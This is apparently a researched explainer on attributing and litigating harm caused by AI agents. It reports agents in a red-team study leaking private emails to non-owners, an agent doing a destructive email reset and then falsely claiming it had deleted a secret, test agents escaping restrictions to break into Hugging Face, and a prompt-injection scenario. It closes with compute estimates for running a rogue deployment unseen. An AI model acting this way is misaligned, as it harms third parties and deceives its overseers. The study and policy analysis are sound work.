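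Tools have scored much higher on errors that researchers inserted on purpose. Duan and colleagues' method found the faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 such runs, but in only 27.1% of TraceElephant's natural failures. The method still found 86.8% of the inserted errors when the researchers hid the words that carried the content, so inserted errors may have a recognisable style. On agent software absent from its training data, its overall accuracy dropped to 49%, no better than always choosing the last step. Similarly, *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9% accuracy in identifying the faulty step in its main test, but Duan and colleagues measured 18.8% when they tried its method on TraceElephant. An investigator should therefore check what kind of failures a tool was tested on before relying on its reported accuracy.

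More capable models help less than expected, partly because they stop looking for evidence too soon. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the records of 50 failed runs to diagnose, with a median length of 286,000 tokens. It scored 0.471 out of 1 on its first attempt and 0.479 after three requests to reconsider. When the requests were to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined, it scored 0.608. On short logs, where it had already read nearly everything, the same requests didn't help, and made GPT-5.5's diagnoses worse.

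In some of those 50 runs, the test itself was at fault, for example because its grading didn't match its instructions. Opus 4.8 flagged only 5% of these defects at first, and 50% after searching further. In the flour case, an AI investigator could similarly blame one of the agents and easily overlook the ordering system. A missing approval rule is especially easy to overlook because it leaves no entry in the log.

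Experts disagree about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts examine 289 runs. They differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Language models that were asked several times gave a range of answers that matched the experts' range well. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated the models by accepting only one answer. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

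Some of the low scores therefore come from ambiguity in the question rather than from the software. That ambiguity is still a problem in a dispute, because each side could find an honest expert who blames a different step. Automated diagnosis is more useful for deciding which steps to examine first. On CatchBench, Duan and colleagues' method placed the faulty step among its top three candidates in 77.8% of runs.

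### When anyone can instruct the agent

In the flour case, one employee gave the instruction. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what happens when many people can give an agent instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to email, chat and a command line. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also send it messages.

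The agents carried out most requests from these non-owners unless they looked obviously harmful. They listed and transferred files, ran commands and looked things up online, although none of this benefited their owners. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent called Ash to send him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Ash then sent him the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to disclose a social security number in an email. When the same non-owner asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis supplied it, including the number, bank details and medical information.

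The clearest case of diffuse responsibility began when a researcher called Natalie emailed Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so after some discussion it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and Natalie approved this twice. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and its owner, Chris, had to set everything up again. The reset also failed to delete the email, which Chris found in the online mailbox.

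Natalie asked for the deletion and approved the reset. Chris, the agent's owner, had given Ash control of the email setup but no way to delete a message, and nothing in that setup prevented a non-owner from ordering a reset. The model's developer had shaped how Ash responded to conflicting requests. Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible in such conflicts and say they don't have an answer. An agent ID would have led an investigator to Chris, who hadn't asked for any of this. To find Natalie, the investigator would need a log of who gave each instruction and whether anyone had checked that person's authority to give it.

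The study doesn't show how often agents behave like this. The researchers gave the agents unusually broad permissions and looked for single examples of serious failures. OpenClaw was also at an early stage, and some of its functions didn't work properly.

Damage is even harder to trace when an agent can edit its own instructions. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, operating rules and long-term memory in ordinary files, which the agent can change during a conversation. If someone other than its owner persuades an agent on Monday to add a rule, and the rule causes damage on Friday, Friday's log will show the agent following its instructions. An investigator needs earlier versions of the files to see where the rule came from.

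### Mapping each party's contribution

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for courts handling cases with several contributors. They note that nobody can sue an AI system, while the people behind it can argue that they aren't liable because it acted independently. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool.

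One proposal is for courts to treat how an AI system operated as evidence about the people who built and used it. A court would examine the goal the system was pursuing as a proxy for intent, the consequences it predicted as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for reasonable care. The Operational Agency Graph places these findings in a diagram of who and what influenced whom, including developers, fine-tuners (companies that adapt a model by further training), deployers and users. The aim is to trace responsibility and divide it among the humans and companies, without making the AI system a legal person.

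A graph of the flour case would start with the cancelled deliveries and work backwards. The first agent was pursuing the employee's goal of closing dead accounts. The sub-agent pursued the same goal until it read the directory, then followed the attacker's instruction. The graph would therefore distinguish the employee's influence on the bakeries from the attacker's, even though both reached the bakeries through the same agents.

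The evidence on foresight depends on what the first agent produced before it acted. If it listed the deliveries that would stop, the wholesaler will have trouble arguing that nobody could have predicted the result. Several parties could have added safeguards. The wholesaler could have required approval for closing many accounts, the company that built or adapted the agent could have separated web text from instructions, and the developer could have trained the model to resist instructions in web text. If the product came with an approval step and the wholesaler switched it off, that failure would trace to the wholesaler alone.

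This makes it harder for any party to claim that responsibility stops with the agent. But the graph is only as reliable as the log it is built from, and it can't determine how much each contribution should count, which depends on what the law required of each party, including under the rules on negligence and product liability. Mukherjee and Chang argued in earlier work that human and machine contributions become too entangled to separate fully, which is a reason not to expect exact shares.

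### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators used this reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would be an obvious place to look in the flour case. It is valuable evidence because the model produces it before the damage occurs and it becomes part of the input for whatever the model does next. If the first agent wrote that 60 closures seemed high and then went ahead, it clearly had a warning sign available.

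The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted, because it may not mention everything that affected the result. For example, the sub-agent might write that the directory lists these bakeries as closed and never mention the hidden line. Investigators often have no reasoning to examine, because companies that sell access to models may keep it hidden. Raj and colleagues warn that the real error may then occur in a part of the run that investigators can't see and show up only later.

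An agent's later explanations are even less trustworthy. The model generates them as new text from whatever records it still has, and they can be wrong about simple facts. Ash claimed to have deleted Natalie's secret when the email was still there. The next day, it published an account of the episode as proof that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". Another agent then accused Ash of deleting the password without authorisation, although Natalie had requested the deletion.

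A better test is to run the system again with one thing changed. Chen and colleagues did this to check their suspicions about particular steps, but it raised their accuracy at identifying the exact step only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Rerunning the system could be more useful in a single serious case, where investigators already have a short list of causes and can run it many times. They need many runs because a model can respond differently to the same input. They also need the original model version, which the developer may have withdrawn, and a copy of everything the agents read.

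Suppose investigators repeat the flour run 100 times without changes, and the agents wrongly close the accounts in 92 runs. Removing the hidden line cuts that to 2 runs, and keeping the line but making the employee's instruction precise cuts it to 35. Both the line and the vague instruction therefore contributed, and the line mattered more. But the two reductions, 90 and 57, add up to 147, more than the 92 closures that occurred, because many of the closures needed both conditions. So a court can't simply read the reductions as shares of the blame.

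## Who is legally liable for the damage?

A judge can't order an AI agent to compensate the bakeries, because neither American nor EU law recognises an agent as a legal person. A claimant has to find a person or company that is liable for what the agent did. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright, the United States still had no federal statute on liability for AI agents in early November 2026. Claimants there have to use older rules, many of which differ from state to state.

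Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the technology itself was at fault. But the company can argue that its own conduct didn't lead to the injury, or that others share responsibility, according to The Indian Express. The claimant still has to prove a case under one of the ordinary liability rules.

### Negligence

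To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused damage of a foreseeable kind. Because the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the damage, the experts The Indian Express consulted expect most civil suits over escaped agents to rest on negligence.

When a developer's own agent escapes from a test, the developer will probably argue that it couldn't have foreseen the escape. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* The foreseeability argument is fairly good for the first incidents in May but much weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, because by then OpenAI's staff knew that agents had got around its restrictions several times. Each public incident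 also makes the next one easier to foresee, including for other developers.

The standard of reasonable care is less clear, because no court has decided how securely a developer must isolate a hacking test. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes examining five layers of human choice. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* lists them as the system's objective, its training, the conditions of its deployment, the user's instructions, and the monitoring afterwards. Hilbert argues that a company is responsible for the kinds of failure it knows about, even if it can't predict every output. In the Hugging Face case, a claimant would probably focus on monitoring, because OpenAI's responders found the misbehaving agents in June and let the run continue.

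More than one company may have been careless. Meta says one of its incidents happened because Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking abilities, gave a model internet access by mistake. A victim could sue both companies, and they could then sue each other. Customers of the company that suffered the break-in may also sue it if they think it protected their data badly.

If an outsider hijacks a customer's agent, the operator's liability depends mostly on the precautions it took. The flour wholesaler let an agent close 60 accounts without approval. The bakeries could argue that a careful company would have required a person to confirm the closures, because planted instructions are a well-known risk. Whoever planted the instructions is also liable, but the bakeries may never identify them.

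A customer who uses an agent to commit a crime is liable for the damage. A claim against the developer is harder, because courts often hold that a criminal's deliberate act relieves others of responsibility for the harm. They make exceptions when the crime was the kind of risk the defendant should have guarded against. A developer that ignored repeated warnings about an account would therefore be more likely to be held liable than one that closed it promptly.

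American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, unless the parties had a special relationship. This limit affects many agent cases, including that of the shop owner, who lost a morning's sales. Hugging Face would have a better argument, since it could try to show that the agents damaged its servers or data.

### Tool or employee?

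In law, an "agent" is normally a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. An employer must usually pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in this sense.

Dickinson Wright considers this bad for companies. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee had gone off on private business, but a company can't make that excuse for a tool. However, the rule also helps companies, because they are automatically liable for a human clerk's carelessness but generally not for a tool's mistakes. The wholesaler would be liable if a clerk had carelessly closed the bakeries' accounts, but if a tool closed them, the claimant would generally have to show that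 the wholesaler itself was careless or that the tool was defective. The firm's summary of the law, "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", is therefore too broad for negligence.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, a vendor of hiring software, was liable for discrimination as the employers' "agent". The argument treated the company as the agent, not its program.

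### What contracts settle, and whom they protect

The bakeries' best claim is probably for breach of contract. If the wholesaler promised flour for Monday and didn't deliver it, the bakeries don't have to prove that anyone was careless or work out whether the sub-agent or the ordering system was at fault. Their contract may still limit how much they can recover.

Companies can also make new contracts through their agents without meaning to. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract formed by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no human reviewed it. A customer whose hijacked agent orders gift cards may therefore have to pay for them, unless she has one of the usual contract defences, such as mistake.

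A Canadian tribunal applied a similar principle in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had told him. The decision doesn't bind American courts, though Dickinson Wright expects them to agree.

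Contract law rarely helps the victim of an escaped agent, because the two sides usually have no contract with each other. Hugging Face may be an exception, because OpenAI was one of its customers. Hugging Face might have a contract claim if its terms of service prohibited what the agents did.

Model providers use contracts to protect themselves from liability. Dickinson Wright describes the updated commercial terms of one of the largest AI companies, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such terms are defensible where the customer chose badly, because the provider never saw the wholesaler's approval rules and couldn't know what "dead accounts" meant. They are harder to defend where the model itself is at fault, because the wholesaler can't inspect or retrain it.

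The bakeries never signed these terms, so they can still sue the provider. But if they sue the wholesaler and win, the terms may stop the wholesaler from recovering the money from the provider. A small business could then have to pay for a flaw in a model it rented.

Several proposals would restrict contract terms that shift or limit liability. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written a model bill for legislators to adopt. It would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others (*Product Liability Model Bill One Pager*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, from March 2026, would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026).

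### Is an agent a defective product?

American product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer or seller over a defective product, often without proving negligence. The defect can be a flawed design or a missing warning. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and for a long time it was doubtful whether software counted as a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court let product liability claims proceed over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court thought the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by one court, and it didn't find that the chatbot was defective.

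Product liability fits best when a customer's agent fails in ordinary use. The bakeries could argue that an agent which obeys instructions hidden in a web page has a defective design. They would often have to describe a better design that was feasible at the time, which could be difficult because no developer has a complete defence against planted instructions. Purely financial loss is again a problem, because product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to other property.

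It fits a developer's own tests much less well. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used the unreleased research model, so there was no sale and arguably no product. Customers can buy GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the version in the test, which ran without some of its usual safeguards.

If a malicious customer caused the damage, the developer will argue that the customer misused the product. This defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and most developers test their models for this kind of misuse.

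Two federal proposals would make product claims easier. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, missing warnings or broken promises about a product, or under strict liability, which doesn't require fault. Deployers would be liable if they modified the product without authorisation or misused it. Otherwise, they could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and able to pay, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Blackburn's draft would cover financial harm too. It also includes joint and several liability, so if both companies contributed to the damage, the bakeries could collect the full amount from either one without proving each company's share. The companies would then divide the cost between themselves.

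### Breaking in without intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, is chiefly a criminal statute, but victims with losses of at least $5,000 can also sue under it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the main elements of a claim: the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, had no authorisation or exceeded it, and obtained information as a result.

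Someone who tells an agent to break into a bank satisfies the intent requirement, but the owner of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent probably doesn't. A developer whose agents escape a hacking test is a less clear case, because it intended them to hack, but only inside the test. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intent would be hard to attribute to the company.

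Michael Zweiback, who used to head a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors have statutes they could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. The CFAA covers reckless damage, but only when it follows intentional access, so under that provision a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company meant to access the computer.

In August an appeals court ruled on a different part of the statute, the meaning of "access". The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step. Amazon complained that the assistant disguised its requests as ordinary browsing and continued after several demands to stop (Ballard Spahr, 2026). In March a trial judge had ordered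 Perplexity to keep the assistant out of password-protected accounts. She found the account holders' permission irrelevant. The order never took effect, because higher-court stays suspended it during the appeal.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It held that the CFAA "contemplates access by a person", and that the person accessing Amazon was the user, not Perplexity or its assistant. The court read California's computer crime law the same way (Ravia and Hammer, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, had urged the court to reject Amazon's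 broader reading.

The ruling doesn't settle what happens when an agent breaks in on its own. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and sent the case back to the trial court. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding. They also relied on facts that are missing in a developer's test. They stressed, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs directions from the user. Comet's users had chosen to visit Amazon and had accounts there, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and nobody had chosen to visit the site.

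Lawyers can extend the court's reasoning in two ways. If an agent is only a tool, the person behind it accesses the computer. In a developer's own test, that person would be the developer, and the claimant would then only have to prove intent. But lawyers could also argue that no person accessed Hugging Face, because no person directed the agents there, and so the CFAA would not apply. The court had no reason to choose between these readings.

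The ruling makes it harder for the shop owner to use the CFAA against a company that merely supplies a shopping assistant. If her visitor is a customer's agent, she would have to sue the customer, whose name she doesn't know.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further than the United States in adapting product liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software comes on a disk or runs in the cloud. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to prove negligence.

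Suppose a family buys a household agent in January 2027 and it permanently deletes their photo archive. The directive makes the family's claim easier to prove in several ways.

1. The family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, for example that the photos disappeared while the agent was sorting them.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the session log. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
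3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If the case is so technical that the family would still have excessive difficulty proving it, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. The family then has to show only that what it can't fully prove is likely.
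5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service, and it can't reduce what it owes the family by showing that a third party contributed, for instance by planting an instruction on a web page. It also remains responsible for defects caused by later updates under its control.

These rules address a problem in almost every claim over an agent, that the defendant has the evidence. But a court can order a company to hand over only what it has, so a company that never kept a log has no log to disclose. The family could still rely on the other presumptions, but it would have less evidence.

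Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face, RubyGems and the bakeries therefore couldn't use it. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would probably protect the developer of an internal research model. Businesses must instead rely on contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

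The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable as the manufacturer.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to AI agents, with separate tests for operators and developers, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk.

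An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The operator would have to know that it was running the agent, but not that the agent was hacking. OpenAI, for example, knew in early July that it was running its agents, though it didn't know they were inside Hugging Face. A court would then have to decide what was reckless, which normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. MeriTalk's summary applies the word to the agent, but its article *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Hawley's version is easier to apply, because a court can examine what people knew and decided. If the agent had to be reckless, the court would first have to decide whether a program can consciously ignore anything.

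Under the bill, a developer that knew or had reason to know its agent could hack would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. Developers that test their models for this ability will usually have that knowledge, so most cases would depend on which safeguards were reasonable. Courts decide a similar question in negligence cases, but here the penalty could include prison. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly or "face prison time".

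In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both operator and developer, so both tests would apply to conduct of this kind. If a customer misuses an agent, the operator test would apply to the customer and the developer test to the company that trained the model. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either party from committing hacking offences.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is a purely civil proposal, as far as its sponsor has presented it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 7 October as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Third parties are people, like the shop owner, who have no contract with the developer.

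Some lawyers would hold AI developers liable for the damage their agents do, however careful the developers had been. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt this rule, known as strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer without proper safeguards to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The common law already applies strict liability to people who keep wild animals, so the tiger's owner would generally have to pay even if the cage had been locked. Under strict liability for AI, a victim of an escaped agent would need to show only whose agent it was and what damage it did. The disadvantage is that a careful developer would pay as much for each incident as a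 careless one, though it should have fewer incidents.

### Who should bear the cost?

Supporters of liability want it to compensate victims and make developers more careful. Hawley predicted at the hearing that companies would give training more attention if they knew they would be liable for their agents' actions. Without liability, developers learn from a risky test while a volunteer-run registry pays for the clean-up. The main alternative is a set of voluntary safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September, which President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

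Deterrence depends on tracing, however. For four months, for instance, the RubyGems maintainers had nobody to sue. If victims can identify the responsible developer in only one of four equally damaging incidents, a developer that fully compensates the victims it is traced to still pays for only a quarter of the damage. Courts can correct for this by awarding punitive damages, but usually only for especially bad conduct.

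The main objection to liability is that developers who fear prosecution might run fewer tests of how dangerous their models are, or disclose fewer of their failures. The Hawley–Murphy bill partly discourages deliberate ignorance, because it also covers developers that merely had reason to know what their agents could do. It is less clear what would keep companies willing to disclose failures. Anthropic reported break-ins that no victim had publicly linked to it, and a lawyer worried about criminal charges might well have advised against reporting them. Republican senators at the hearing worried instead that new restrictions would help China catch up.

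Developers of open-weight models object that they can't withdraw a published model or stop a user from training the safeguards away. If "reasonable safeguards" means safeguards that survive such training, developers may be able to comply only by not publishing the model. The Future of Life Institute's model bill excuses a developer if a third party alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". But people remove safeguards from open-weight models so often that few developers could call it unforeseeable.

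FBI director Kash Patel takes the narrowest view of criminal liability. He told senators that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime, and that it would be wrong to punish someone who built a model lawfully before a criminal changed and distributed it. This is a good argument for protecting open-weight developers, but it doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case, where the developer was running the model and no criminal had taken it. A rule based only on intent would leave that case, and every case of a misconfigured or hijacked agent, to the civil courts.

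According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, so it would apparently accept that result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But experts warn that existing American law may not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026) expects the administration's approach to cause disputes over who pays, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

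### The first lawsuits and investigations

By early November, two lawsuits had been filed against OpenAI after the incidents, according to Dickinson Wright. Neither came from a company that OpenAI's agents were publicly known to have broken into.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law and its unfair competition law. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to its technical report, its slower development and a model it held back for safety reasons. The nonprofit will have to deal with the Ninth Circuit's reading of "access" in the same computer crime law. California's own courts don't have to follow a federal court on state law, so the nonprofit may still persuade them to read the term differently. Only owners or lessees of the affected computers or data who have suffered a loss can bring a civil claim under the computer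 crime law, so the nonprofit must show that it is one of them or rely on its unfair competition claim.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable. The suit is mainly about consumer protection, and Florida doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack a computer. If the state wins, OpenAI may have to change how it works, but that wouldn't by itself compensate the organisations its agents attacked.

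The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in an industry-wide probe, which an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent, and it can demand internal records that a private claimant would struggle to get. For a first violation, it usually obtains an order to change the practice rather than a fine.

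The organisations with the clearest losses may never sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to, although he worries about agents whose creators aren't accountable for them. Many of the other organisations that OpenAI's agents affected are public bodies or volunteer projects. If these victims settle privately or don't sue at all, courts will have few chances to decide what reasonable care requires of a developer.

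### What a claimant would have to prove

Most of the evidence is in the hands of the company that the claimant wants to sue.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused foreseeable damage | Earlier alerts, decisions to continue, test design, session logs | Developer, operator, testing contractor |
| Product defect (US) | An unsafe design or missing warning, and resulting damage | Safety tests, known failures, alternative designs | Developer |
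| Contract | A promise, its breach and the loss | The agreement, orders, delivery records | Both parties |
| CFAA | Intentional access without authorisation, and a loss of at least $5,000 | Instructions to the agent, staff messages, server logs, repair bills | Operator for intent, victim for access and loss |
| EU directive | A plausible claim at first, then a defect, damage and a causal link, with help from presumptions | Session logs, safety documentation, the damaged property or data | Developer or seller, and the injured person |

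Claimants in American courts can demand internal documents from a defendant, but usually only after the court has accepted that their complaint describes a plausible case. Hugging Face could meet that standard easily, because OpenAI and the outside investigators have published detailed reports on what happened. The host of the German wiki would have less evidence to start with, but OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own, which would otherwise be the hardest thing for him to show.

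The shop owner can't yet name a defendant. American courts often let people in her position sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge to subpoena the cloud firm's customer records. Her lawyer should also immediately ask the cloud firm to preserve its records. If the operator is a small company abroad, she may learn its name but still be unable to collect any money.

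## How much compute does a rogue deployment need, and what can a provider see?

A court order has little effect on an operator whom nobody can find or who has no money. Restricting the operator's access to chips could still stop the agent, but only if a rogue deployment needs enough chips for somebody to notice. Simple calculations show that it needs few.

### Sixteen chips for a trillion parameters

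Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a good test case because anyone can download it. The parameters have been available since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, and the licence lets people retrain the model and use it commercially. They need a separate agreement only to sell access to it.

Mistral (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are "active". Most of the model is made up of 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only four of them plus one that all tokens share. The compute per token therefore depends on the 52 billion active parameters. But the chips have to hold all 1.05 trillion in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

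Memory sets the minimum number of chips. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 14 chips (1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1). Servers usually contain eight such chips, so a more realistic assumption is two servers, with 16 chips in total. This leaves about 230 gigabytes for the text the agents are working on.

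Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, and that the deployment achieves 40% of this. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year's running takes

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set the best-known American compute threshold by requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The sixteen chips would need about 500 years to perform that many operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the sixteen chips would reach in about 50 years.

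The model can also run on fewer than sixteen chips, because newer chips have more memory and an operator can compress the model by storing each parameter less precisely. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that a version compressed to about four bits per parameter takes up some 610 gigabytes and runs on four of Nvidia's B200 chips. By comparison, Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips. Lautier also mentions versions that others have compressed to one or two bits per parameter. These take up between 233 and 378 gigabytes, so they would fit on a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, though nobody has published measurements of how much ability they lose. A desktop would probably serve only a few agents, but no cloud firm would have a record of it.

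Other open-weight models need even less memory. The next table lists model sizes and scores from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, along with memory needs calculated the same way as before. The scores come from an index of general ability by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which tested a preview of the Mistral model.

| Model | Score | Parameters (total / active) | Minimum number of 80 GB chips | FLOP per token |
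|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 1.0 trillion / 42 billion | 13 | 8.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 45 | 753 billion / 40 billion | 10 | 8.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 44 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 35 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 320 billion / 18 billion | 4 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 552 billion / 16 billion | 7 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 | 1.05 trillion / 52 billion | 14 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |

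The number of chips a model needs is a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do with it. GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than the Mistral preview and needs less than a third of the memory. Four chips could hold the model but would have no memory left for the text it processes, while a single eight-chip server would be ample. The two models tied at 50 on Artificial Analysis' separate cybersecurity index, which is probably closer to what a criminal operator cares about.

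### How many agents could the chips serve?

Mistral Large 4 needs about two operations per active parameter to process each token, or roughly 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 40% of peak speed, the sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for about 61,500 tokens per second. If each agent reads and writes an average of 50 tokens per second, the chips could serve about 1,200 agents at once, which is about as many as used the message board in OpenAI's test.

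This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the calculation includes only arithmetic. To write a token, the chips must also fetch parameters from their memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. They can fetch the parameters once and use them to write tokens for many agents, but each agent also needs memory for the text it has already processed. If 1,200 agents share 230 gigabytes, each gets about 190 megabytes, and an agent with a long history could need many times that. The calculation also leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging data with each other and the extra arithmetic that long texts require.

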